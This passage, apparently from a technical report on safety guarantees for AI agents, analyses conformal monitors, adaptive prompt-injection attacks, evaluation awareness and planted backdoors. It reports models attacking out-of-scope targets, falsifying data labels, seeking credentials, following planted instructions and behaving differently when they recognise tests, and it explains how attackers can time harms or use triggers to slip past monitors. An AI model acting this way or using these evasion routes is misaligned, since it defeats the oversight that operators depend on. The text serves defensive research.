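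The evaluation compared four methods on recorded command-line tasks from the Intercode benchmark. An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, 0.5 in this table.

| Method | Unsafe actions blocked | Blocked actions that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each fact | 70.2% | 100% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 70.2% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% |
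| Relaxation | 100% | 100% |

The relaxation took 0.22 seconds on average and Praline took 1.0. On a separate set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software, the relaxation was slower, at 1.9 seconds against 0.33.

The perfect score for blocking follows from the theorem, because a bound that is never too low can't miss an action whose worst-case risk is above the threshold. The relaxation also rarely blocked anything unnecessarily, which is the more informative result. But the experiment doesn't measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and used the exact linear program to decide which actions were unsafe. They also left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact program was too slow on those tasks.

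Knowing about correlations can lower the bound. If confidential messages tend to occur together, the upper bound on the combined risk in the two-message example falls from 0.70 to 0.59. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that all the input files were positively correlated, the simulation that assumed independence blocked too many safe actions. At a threshold of 0.2, only 61% of the actions it blocked were unsafe, compared with 98% for the relaxation.

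Without knowledge of how the risks at different steps are related, the bounds become useless in long runs. A hundred steps that each carry a 1% risk have a union bound of 100%, while assuming independence would give 63%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this drift towards 100% is their method's main limitation. The monitor also needs a rule for how each command passes on sensitive data, and nobody can write such rules in advance for scripts that the agent writes during a run.

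The method assumes that attackers can't change the tools' error rates. A company might test a redaction tool on ordinary documents and find that it fails 10% of the time. But an attacker might make the tool fail every time by writing account numbers in words, and the bound of 0.30 would then be wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that the assumption is reasonable if a tool receives only trusted input or resists deliberate manipulation, but they don't test either condition.

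An arbitrary model can also make the probabilities wrong without changing any tool. Among files with a score of 0.2, perhaps one in five is sensitive. A model that has read the files could always choose a sensitive one to send, just as the second coin could always differ from a flip that had already happened. A more cautious monitor would use a range of 0 to 100% for any probability that an attacker or the model could exploit. Doing this for the redaction tool alone would raise the bound in the example from 30% to 100%, and the monitor would block the email.

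## Conformal bounds on an agent's actions

A monitor that computes the risk of an action needs accurate probabilities, and an attacker may be able to make them wrong. Conformal methods need only a score that ranks cases by how suspicious they look, which can come from a language model or a hand-written formula. They then use past cases with known outcomes to set the highest score at which the agent may act alone. If the score ranks cases poorly, the agent sends more of them to people, but the guarantee still holds as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

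### A threshold from past cases

Suppose the company has 999 forged invoices and a program that gives each one a suspicion score. The company sets a threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The agent may handle a new invoice alone only if the invoice scores below the threshold, and staff handle the rest.

If a new forgery is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by score (assuming no ties). It gets through only if it scores below the threshold, meaning it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the probability is 10/1,000, or 1%.

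Exchangeability means that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although each card affects which ones remain. Forgeries collected over several years may not be exchangeable, because if forgers improve, the newest forgery will tend to have one of the lowest scores.

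This ranking argument is the core of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, describe its more common form, which produces a set of possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, each answer's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives it. The method sets a threshold so that about 90% of the correct answers in past cases scored at or below it. For a new question, it keeps every answer that scores at or below the threshold. The resulting set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, and this percentage is called coverage.

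An agent can then act alone when the prediction set contains a single answer and ask a person when it contains several. But 90% coverage is an average over all questions, so the agent may be right less often on the questions it decides alone. If one question in five produces a single answer, all the errors could fall on those questions, and half of the agent's own decisions would be wrong.

### Conformal risk control

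Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method from coverage to any loss between 0 and 1, such as whether a payment was harmful. Let λ be the highest score on which the agent may act alone. Raising λ must never reduce the loss on any case. Let R be the average loss over n calibration cases, the past cases used to set the threshold. The method picks the largest λ for which

> (n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

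The expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

The added 1 counts the new case's loss as the worst possible. To see why this works, suppose the company knew the new case's losses and chose the largest λ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases within α. The rule never gives a higher λ than this, because the new case's actual loss can't exceed the worst possible loss. The hypothetical choice depends on all n + 1 cases equally, so exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss under that choice equal to their average, which is at most α.

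With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.01, the rule requires the number of harmful actions plus one to be at most 10, so at most 9 harmful actions may pass. The same number of old forgeries score below the tenth lowest.

Even if no harmful action passes, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so α can't be lower than that. A limit of one in a million needs 999,999 calibration cases, and a limit of one in a billion needs almost a billion. Plain testing needs about three times as many clean runs for a 95% bound at the same rate, so conformal methods still need very large samples to bound rare harms. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) point out in *G-CARB* that no threshold qualifies when α is below 1/(n + 1), so the only safe setting is to stop every action.

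The choice of cases matters, as it does in plain testing. If the 999 cases were ordinary invoices except for about two forgeries, the agent could pay them all and still satisfy the rule at α = 0.01.

### An average over calibration sets and cases

The 1% is an average over both the calibration set and the new case. Once the company has fixed its threshold, the share of forgeries the agent lets through is also fixed, and it may be higher than 1%. In the example, it is higher than 1% for about 46% of possible calibration sets, and above about 1.6% for one set in twenty. The company can't tell whether its own calibration set is one of these.

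The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular invoice, supplier or tool. If one supplier's name appears on 1.5% of forgeries, the agent could let through 30% of those and 0.5% of the rest, and still let through less than 1% of all forgeries.

High-probability methods guard against an unlucky calibration set. For example, the company could require the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, instead of the corrected average, to be at most 1%. It could then let through only 4 of the 999 old forgeries instead of 9, but at least 95% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true rate is within the limit. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, prove that this guarantee holds even though the company picks the threshold after looking at the data, provided the cases are independent.

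Learn then Test (Angelopoulos et al., 2021) works even when the loss can rise and fall as a setting changes. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, correcting for the number of tests. It keeps only the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. With high probability, every setting it keeps has a risk of at most α.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) derives a guarantee of this kind for a monitor that stops runs likely to fail. The monitor looks for combinations of simple signs, such as a failed tool call and a repeated action, and accumulates evidence as the run continues. With high probability over the training runs, the bounds hold for the particular monitor learned from them. They assume that successful runs are exchangeable with one another, that failing runs are too, and that leaving out one training run would change the monitor little.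 On a set of programming tasks, the monitor saved 34% of the agent's tokens but intervened in 13.6% of the runs that didn't need it.

### What counts as one case

Rahman and colleagues show that averaging over all the arguments of a tool call can hide harm in the important ones. Text from a stranger may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient or the account that receives a payment. In their tests, recipients, accounts and other "targets" made up about 12% of arguments, so a 1% limit on violations across all arguments would allow about 8% of targets to be violated. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results, a method with a 10% limit across all arguments had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

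Their solution is to set a separate threshold and limit for each role an argument can play. The score measures how much more an argument resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. On recorded runs from six models, the share of attacked runs in which a high-risk argument got through fell from 39.7% to zero. But the method also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless arguments, and estimated task completion fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the method rejected flagged calls, or to 25.2% when it restored a trusted value instead.

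Most of the benefit under changed conditions came from setting separate thresholds for each role. When Rahman and colleagues kept old thresholds and switched to new attacks or models, ordinary per-role thresholds and conformal ones both stayed within the 2% limit in every condition. Conformal calibration helped when they set new thresholds from the changed data, raising the share of conditions within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

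Using separate thresholds also leaves less data to calibrate each one. Passwords and other credentials were so rare that each calibration set contained at most 22 of them, too few for a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The resulting guarantee covers the group as a whole, so violations could still be concentrated among the credentials.

Counting individual steps causes a similar problem. If an agent takes 20 steps and one of them leaks a private file, its harmful-step rate is 5%, but the file has leaked. Yu and colleagues count the whole run as harmful if any harm occurs before their monitor stops it. They tested this on 984 recorded AgentDojo runs from each of two models, using half to calibrate and half to test, and repeated the random split 200 times. Calibrating on the harmful-step rate kept that rate within its limit, but at three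 of the four limits reported, the share of harmful runs was the same as with no monitor (13.3% in two cases and 22.5% in the third). Calibrating on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the limit.

The company can use recorded runs to predict the effect of Yu and colleagues' monitor because the monitor doesn't affect the agent until it stops the run. A monitor that warns the agent or prompts it to retry changes what the agent does next, so the company would need new runs with that monitor in place.

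Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) present CORA, a system for agents that operate phone apps. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or typed entry. Actions that score above a conformal threshold go to a second model, which can abort the task, ask the user or tell the agent to reconsider. Feng and colleagues write that setting α to 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent takes on its own, but their formula averages over all proposed actions. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 100, of which 10 are harmful, the rate is 1% by the formula and 10% among the actions it carried out.

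On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%, while AutoGLM, the agent it controls, had a rate of 3.58% on its own. CORA was much better at deciding when to intervene, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed interventions and false alarms) of 85% against 40%. The tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the conformal guarantee did not apply to them. In a new setting, a system with a calibrated threshold can therefore do more harm than the same agent without one.

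ToolChain-CRC also uses the whole run. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, score each step for problems such as weak evidence or a suspicious tool result, then combine the scores as

> run score = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × …

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give a run score of 0.35. In one simulation, the searches and tools became less reliable after calibration. A threshold based only on the final answer let through failures in 10.4% of runs, against a target of 8%. A threshold based on the whole run reduced this to 1.3%, and giving more weight to similar past runs reduced it to 0.6%. The three methods intervened in 57%, 64% and 68% of runs, respectively.

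### Adjusting the threshold during use

Conformal decision theory drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Instead, it adjusts the agent's caution after each action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the rule, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. If λ now stands for the level of caution and ℓ for the loss from the latest action, then

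> new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.099 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.001. It therefore takes 99 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action.

The guarantee requires some level of caution at which harm stops. For the invoice agent, this could be the level at which staff handle every invoice. Once λ passes that level it can only fall, so it never rises more than η above it. Adding up all the changes to λ then limits the total loss. If λ starts at 0 and the safe level is 1, the average loss over the first T actions is at most

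> 0.01 + 11/T.

After 1,000 actions the limit is 2.1%, and it approaches 1% as T grows. The limit holds for any sequence of cases, even one an attacker chooses, but the attacker can still choose when the harm occurs. After 1,000 harmless actions λ will have fallen by 1, and it takes about ten harmful actions to bring it back up. An attacker could therefore wait for a quiet period and then get ten forgeries paid in a row, and the guarantee would still hold.

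The rule also requires feedback on which actions were harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that delaying this feedback by up to D actions adds at most D/T to the limit. If the company learns of each forgery within 1,000 invoices, or 50 days of work, the delay adds at most 20 percentage points to the limit after a year with 5,000 invoices. A forgery that nobody discovers counts as a harmless payment and makes the agent less cautious.

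Overman and Bayati use the rule to let weaker models supervise a stronger one. Several overseers score each proposed action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system adds up the differences between the two sets of scores, multiplies the total by λ and subtracts the result from the stronger model's rating of the action. It then takes the action with the highest remaining value.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices, while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. Over ten games of 100 steps, target violation rates of 5%, 10% and 15% produced actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The agent earned about as much reward at the 15% target as it did without oversight, but about a quarter less at 5%. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets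 in a test with a coding agent that sometimes had instructions to plant security flaws. Overman and Bayati caution that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes stricter only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first harmful action is catastrophic.

### When other agents change the scores

An agent may consult other agents before it acts, and their answers can break exchangeability even if the tasks stay the same. Hu and Su calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the invented agents disagreed with each other, or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose slightly.

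An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su combined the four models' answers and attacked the 10% of questions on which the combined system was least confident. The attacker did not need to know the correct answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a company that monitored average coverage might not notice.

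The attack also defeated the rule that the system acts alone when only one answer remains. When the conversation changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer without asking anyone 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the figure was 71%. If the invoice agent asked several purchasing agents whether an order was genuine, an attacker who controlled their replies could exploit the same weakness.

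When conditions change, the usual fix is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose 900 of the 999 old forgeries were plain and 99 contained a fake approval, but half of all new forgeries contain one. Each plain forgery then gets a weight of about 5/9, and each one with a fake approval gets a weight of about 5. In the rule for conformal risk control, these weights multiply the losses, and the new case's weight replaces the added 1. For a new forgery with a fake approval, the weights add up to 1,000, so the 1% limit allows a total weighted loss of 10. The new case uses 5 of that, and the remaining 5 covers losses on nine plain forgeries or one with a fake approval.

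This repair assumes that the mix of inputs has changed but the relationship between an input and its correct answer has not. It also requires the right weights, which are hard to estimate for text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, trains a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, and computes the weights from the classifier's output. The method needs a batch of new prompts but not their correct answers. It works only if the numbers capture the differences that matter and the classifier estimates the weights well. If the new cases are very different from the old ones, the ordinary weighted method may keep every possible answer, so Lin and colleagues limit the weight of the new case.

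*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the new cases are a different mixture of groups already in the calibration data. A classifier estimates which group each new case belongs to. In one version of the method, the classifier's estimates need to be right only on average over the new cases. The assumption about groups would fail if the new cases included a kind of forgery that the company had never collected.

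An agent's actions can also change the mix of inputs it sees next. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) accounts for this by reweighting the calibration data when it selects how the agent should behave.

ToolChain-CRC combines weights with an allowance for any remaining difference between old and new runs. It assumes that risk can change only in proportion to a measured change in the runs, and it estimates the proportion from past data. In a test, the median allowance after conditions changed was 0.675, which added to a target of 0.08 gives a limit of about 75%. That limit would be useless as a guarantee, although the measured risk was only 0.3%. Opoku and Banahene recommend treating a large allowance as a warning to collect new data or send more cases to people.

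This reweighting does not fix the failure Hu and Su found, because the questions were the same before and after the attack. Every weight would be 1, and the threshold would not move. Even if a company counted the other agents' messages as part of the input, the attacker writes those messages and could change them after the company had estimated its weights. Calibrating each model separately did not solve the problem either, since coverage for three of the four models still fell to between 61% and 74%.

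Calibrating on questions that already included the misleading conversations restored coverage to 90%. But the company would have to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect, and the threshold became so loose that most sets contained several answers. The system had acted alone on 44.6% of questions before the attack. With the new threshold, it did so on only 3.6% of the attacked questions and passed nearly all the others to a person.

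## When test results stop describing the deployed agent

Hu and Su's misleading conversations broke a valid conformal guarantee without changing the questions. Bounds from plain testing can fail in similar ways. If an agent pays none of 3,000 forged invoices in testing, the company can be 95% confident that the agent pays fewer than one forgery in a thousand. This holds only for the tested agent and for forgeries drawn from the test distribution D. Next month the company may receive other forgeries, switch to a newer model, or attract a criminal who has studied the agent. The agent could then pay half the forgeries it receives, even though the calculation was correct.

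### How much a small difference matters

If the company knew that deployment differed only slightly from the test, it could adjust the bound. One measure of the difference is total variation, t, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. (This is the statistical distance from the theorem about leaks.) "The agent pays a forged invoice" is one such event, so

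> deployed rate ≤ test rate + t.

With t = 0.01, a bound of 10^-6 becomes 0.010001, so the work that went into reaching 10^-6 is wasted. Deployment can reach this limit if just one invoice in 100 is of a new kind that the agent always pays.

A second measure is the ratio B, the most by which any case becomes more likely in deployment than it was in the test. The failure rate is a sum over cases, each weighted by its probability. If no weight grows by more than a factor of B, neither does the sum:

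> deployed rate ≤ B × test rate.

With B = 3, a bound of 10^-6 becomes 3 × 10^-6, which is still useful. But this requires a much stronger assumption, because B has to cover every case, however rare, and it is infinite if deployment includes a case that the test could never have contained. If the ratio holds for all but a share t of deployed runs, the bound is B × test rate + t, and t again dominates it.

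It is hard to see how anyone could certify that t is small. A program built to tell test runs from live ones can prove that t is large, but its failure would not prove that t is small, because a better program might succeed. To rule out a new trick that appears in one invoice in a million, the company would have to examine about three million live invoices, so it would face the original testing problem again.

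The company can certify B for changes that its scaffold controls. Suppose 10% of test invoices came from recently registered suppliers. If the scaffold never lets such invoices exceed 20% of the agent's work, their share at most doubles and the share of other invoices grows by a factor of at most 1.11, so B is 2. This assumes that the mix of invoices within each group stays the same, but the scaffold can't stop forgers from improving.

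A model provider can compute token probabilities for the versions before and after an update, but would still struggle to certify a useful bound B on how many times as likely any output could become. The provider couldn't check every context. Even if no token in any context became more than 1.01 times as likely, a 500-token output could become 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to 14.5%.

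### New tasks and changed agents

A bound no longer applies when the deployed agent receives new kinds of task, because those tasks aren't drawn from D. The weighted conformal methods described earlier try to correct for this, but they can't account for kinds of case that nobody collected. The agent can also perform better in deployment than its test results suggest, if the company's testers deliberately chose harder invoices than it normally receives.

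When the company edits a prompt, adds a tool or changes the model, the tested agent is no longer the deployed one, even if its tasks stay the same. A small edit can greatly change how often the agent fails. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate. A team that tested with the explicit wording and later cut it to save space would have an agent that fails in about 12% of such runs.

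A test by the safety organization Apollo Research, in the same document, shows the problem at lower rates. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. The runs with the explanation give an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate, but the rate without the explanation was 0.17%, about 11 times that bound.

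A new model can misbehave less overall than its predecessor but more in one particular way. OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but Astra searched for login credentials more often. A company mainly worried about stolen credentials would be more exposed if it upgraded because the total had fallen.

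### Attackers who study the defense

The agent pays forged invoice x with probability r(x). Testing estimates the average of r(x) over D, but a criminal needs only one invoice for which r(x) is high. If such an invoice has probability 10^-9 under D, it adds at most 10^-9 to the test rate. If the criminal sends only that invoice, its probability rises from 10^-9 to 1, so B is a billion. The bound was based on the assumption that nobody would choose inputs by looking for the agent's weaknesses.

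Villa and colleagues therefore define two games for an AI system. In one, the system only has to behave as intended, with no adversary. In the other, an adversary with stated powers, such as writing prompts or adding training data, tries to make it fail. A good score in the first game implies nothing about the second. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, make the same point about training a model never to do something. If the model refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

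In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, mostly programs that propose an attack, score the system's response and use the score to improve the next attempt.

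Most of the defenses then failed more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, two defenses that add protective wording to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but they let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detection filters failed 71% of the time. Attacks on a defense that relied on a hidden second run of the model succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the method and 95% when the attacker did.

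These figures measure how often a determined attacker with plenty of computing power finds a working attack, so they don't predict losses in ordinary use. They also don't show the worst an attacker could do. On a subset of the scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a human contest collectively succeeded every time. If the company had tested only with the program, it would have overestimated the agent's security.

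Newer models resist injection attacks much better. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts. On 1,810 attacks from contests run by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. But the contests took place in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so these attacks are also a fixed list. Even at the internal test's rate, if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better, and could practice on a private copy of the agent, where the company would never see the failed attempts.

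### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It can invalidate a bound even when the tasks look realistic to people, because the bound depends on the agent treating a test invoice as it would a live one.

Suppose the agent recognizes a share s of its tests and never pays a forgery in those. If recognition is unrelated to how convincing the forgery is, the test measures only (1 − s) times the real rate, and the company must divide its bound by 1 − s. With 3,000 clean runs, the corrected bound is 0.2% if s is 50%, and 10% if s is 99%. If the agent recognizes every test, the company learns nothing from the results about live use.

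*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this argument and points out that a model can behave differently in tests without knowing for certain that it is being tested. Any feature that is more common in tests, such as tidier prompts, is enough. The difference may be an accident of training or may serve some purpose of the model's, and test results alone can't show which.

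Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them to identify which were from tests. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

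We can turn these scores into lower bounds on t. At any cutoff, the share of test transcripts that a model flags can exceed the share of real ones by at most t, which caps AUROC at 1 − (1 − t)²/2. A score of 0.89 therefore requires t to be at least 0.53. Some of that difference comes from the choice of material, since the test transcripts included more short questions and the real ones more coding. Even so, a t of 0.01 is indefensible for collections this different.

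A model's ability to recognize a test doesn't show that it acts on that recognition, and studies of behavior disagree even about the direction of the effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured significantly changed success rates, in opposite directions for correct and wrong descriptions.

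By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, but it is a reason not to assume that a new model will respond to tests as the previous one did.

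Recognizing a test can also make a model more reckless if it treats actions in a simulation as having no real consequences. AISI could not tell how much this explained Astra's attacks, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation could attack it in the same way.

The share of runs in which a model mentions being tested is only a rough estimate of s. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned it in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.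 But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers showed awareness.

Even a good estimate of s does not establish how much the behavior changed. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect.

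Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some harms arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model could suspect a test from the task alone. The invoice agent is easier to test because paying a £640 bill is an ordinary task.

### Triggers planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The person who planted the rule can activate it whenever they like, but testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it in their tests.

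*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a model can contain a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing would find. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify, to an ordinary model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

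A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. If the signature scheme is secure, that is computationally infeasible, so no feasible set of tests can distinguish the models. The failure rate on D may be far below 10^-30, and the attacker can still make the model fail on demand.

The theorem applies to any model that testers can only query, but someone with access to the model's internals might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a person who has the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple learning methods that rely on random features, so that part of the proof doesn't cover language models.

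Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a weaker attacker can't achieve the same secrecy. This attacker only adds training examples whose labels reveal which inputs contain the trigger. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and equally many labeled examples can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four models, both the attacker and the defender succeeded with an easily learned rule and failed with a cryptographically hard one.

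This doesn't help the company much, because it has no examples of the trigger and probably no access to the weights. Kaneko also doesn't rule out other ways of planting a trigger, such as tampering with the randomness of training or writing the rule directly into the weights. Whether a trigger is possible therefore depends on who trained and handled the model, and the company can't learn that from its test results.

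### Copies that fail together

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent, each receives one forged invoice a day, and the agent pays 0.1% of these invoices on average. If the failures were independent, about 10 companies would pay on a typical day, and the chance of more than 30 paying would be less than one in a million.

But the copies share the same weights, so an invoice that fools one will probably fool the others. In the extreme case, nobody pays on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day a new trick circulates and all 10,000 companies pay. The average is still 0.1%, but at £1,000 each, that day would cost £10 million.

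A bound on the average failure rate also limits how often many copies fail on the same day. If at least half the copies fail together with probability c, the average rate is at least c/2, so c is at most twice the average, or 0.2% here. This holds however the failures are related, but it still allows such a day about once every 500 days. Testers can learn more by grouping forgeries by trick and checking whether any one trick works nearly every time.

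Copies can also receive the same bad instructions. OpenAI put agents in a simulated environment with a message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. The model Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and the model Astra in none. One post could therefore mislead thousands of copies of a model like Sol at once. OpenAI designed the board to provoke this behavior, so the 52% rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

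### Testing that continues after deployment

The company can keep collecting evidence while the agent works. The table gives the most that four common methods offer against each threat.

| Threat | Sampling live runs | Continuous monitoring | Retesting after changes | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of task | Measures them once they arrive | Alarm after some failures | No help | Help if testers think of them |
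| Changed agent | Measures it late | Alarm after some failures | Measures it before use | Little help |
| Adaptive attacker | Finds past attacks | Alarm after some losses | Little help | Find weaknesses but give no general bound |
| Test recognition | Avoids the problem if the model can't tell which runs count | Same as sampling | No help | No help |
| Planted trigger | Finds it only after use | Alarm only after use | No help | No help, if the trigger is cryptographic |

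Sampling live runs removes the difference between test and deployment, at least for past runs. Staff should choose which runs to check only after the runs have finished, so that nothing in the agent's input can reveal the choice. At 20 invoices a day, collecting 3,000 runs takes 150 days, and only a small share of those runs will involve forged invoices.

Replaying old traffic is faster. To compare Astra and Sol, OpenAI kept the earlier part of each real conversation, had each model write a new ending, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic. When a judge saw an original run beside Astra's version, it picked the original as the real one 57.4% of the time. By the same formula as before, t between the two kinds of run is at least 0.077, over 100 times Astra's rate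 of serious flags (0.063%). Part of this difference arises because other models produced the originals, but the comparison can't show that the rest is small enough to ignore. Replays are better evidence for which of two models misbehaves more often than for how often either does so in live use.

**Continuous monitoring** can use the earlier sequential test in reverse, with p₀ as the acceptable failure rate and q as a higher rate the company wants to detect. With p₀ = 0.1% and q = 1%, each failure multiplies the test's running score, E, by 10, and each clean run lowers it by about 0.9%. The company raises an alarm if E reaches 20, which takes two failures in the first 179 runs, or about nine days. As long as each run's chance of failure, given everything before it, stays at or below p₀, the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most 5%. As before, staff can check E after every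 run. The runs don't have to be independent or come from one distribution, so this test suits a changing world much better than a fixed one.

This alarm responds slowly after a long period without failures. After 1,000 clean runs, E is about 0.0001, and it would take six failures in quick succession to set off the alarm. Restarting E every three months solves this, but each period then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Like the conformal rule that adjusts its threshold during use, the alarm also misses forgeries that nobody discovers and can't prevent the first failure.

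Retesting the agent is the direct answer to a changed prompt, tool or model, but the company has to know about the change. It can ask its provider for a fixed model version and have the scaffold stop the agent if the reported version changes, but it has to trust the provider to report the version correctly.

Adversarial tests are worth running because each successful attack reveals a weakness the company can fix. But the most such a test can do for a defense, Nasr and colleagues write, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A bound from 3,000 failed attacks applies only to attacks drawn from the same attacker, with the same skill and budget. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking program that it had kept out of Astra's training. This shows whether the training carried over to one unfamiliar attacker, but a criminal may find an attack that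 neither this program nor the one used in training would.

Tests run before the harm give no useful bound when the attacker is more capable than the testers, when the model has a cryptographic trigger, or when the model can reliably tell when its actions count. The company can then rely only on its worst-case proofs, which hold in all three cases. But across 10,000 companies, daily caps of £20,000 each allow a total of £200 million a day, and no single company's scaffold can lower that total. A bank that handles all the payments could enforce a shared limit, and the proof would have the same form as the one for the daily cap.

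## Combining a proof about the scaffold with a bound on the model

The company has proved that its invoice agent cannot pay out more than £20,000 in a day, and it has tested how often the agent makes payments that the company doesn't owe. It can combine the two results to calculate an upper limit on its expected losses. It can also use a proof to show that a tested harm is rarer than the tests alone establish, or divide a safety claim into stages and bound each one. The calculations are short, but most are easy to get wrong.

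### Capping the loss and bounding its frequency

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) defines risk as the rate of a failure multiplied by the severity of its worst consequences. A proof about the scaffold can bound the severity, and tests can bound the rate.

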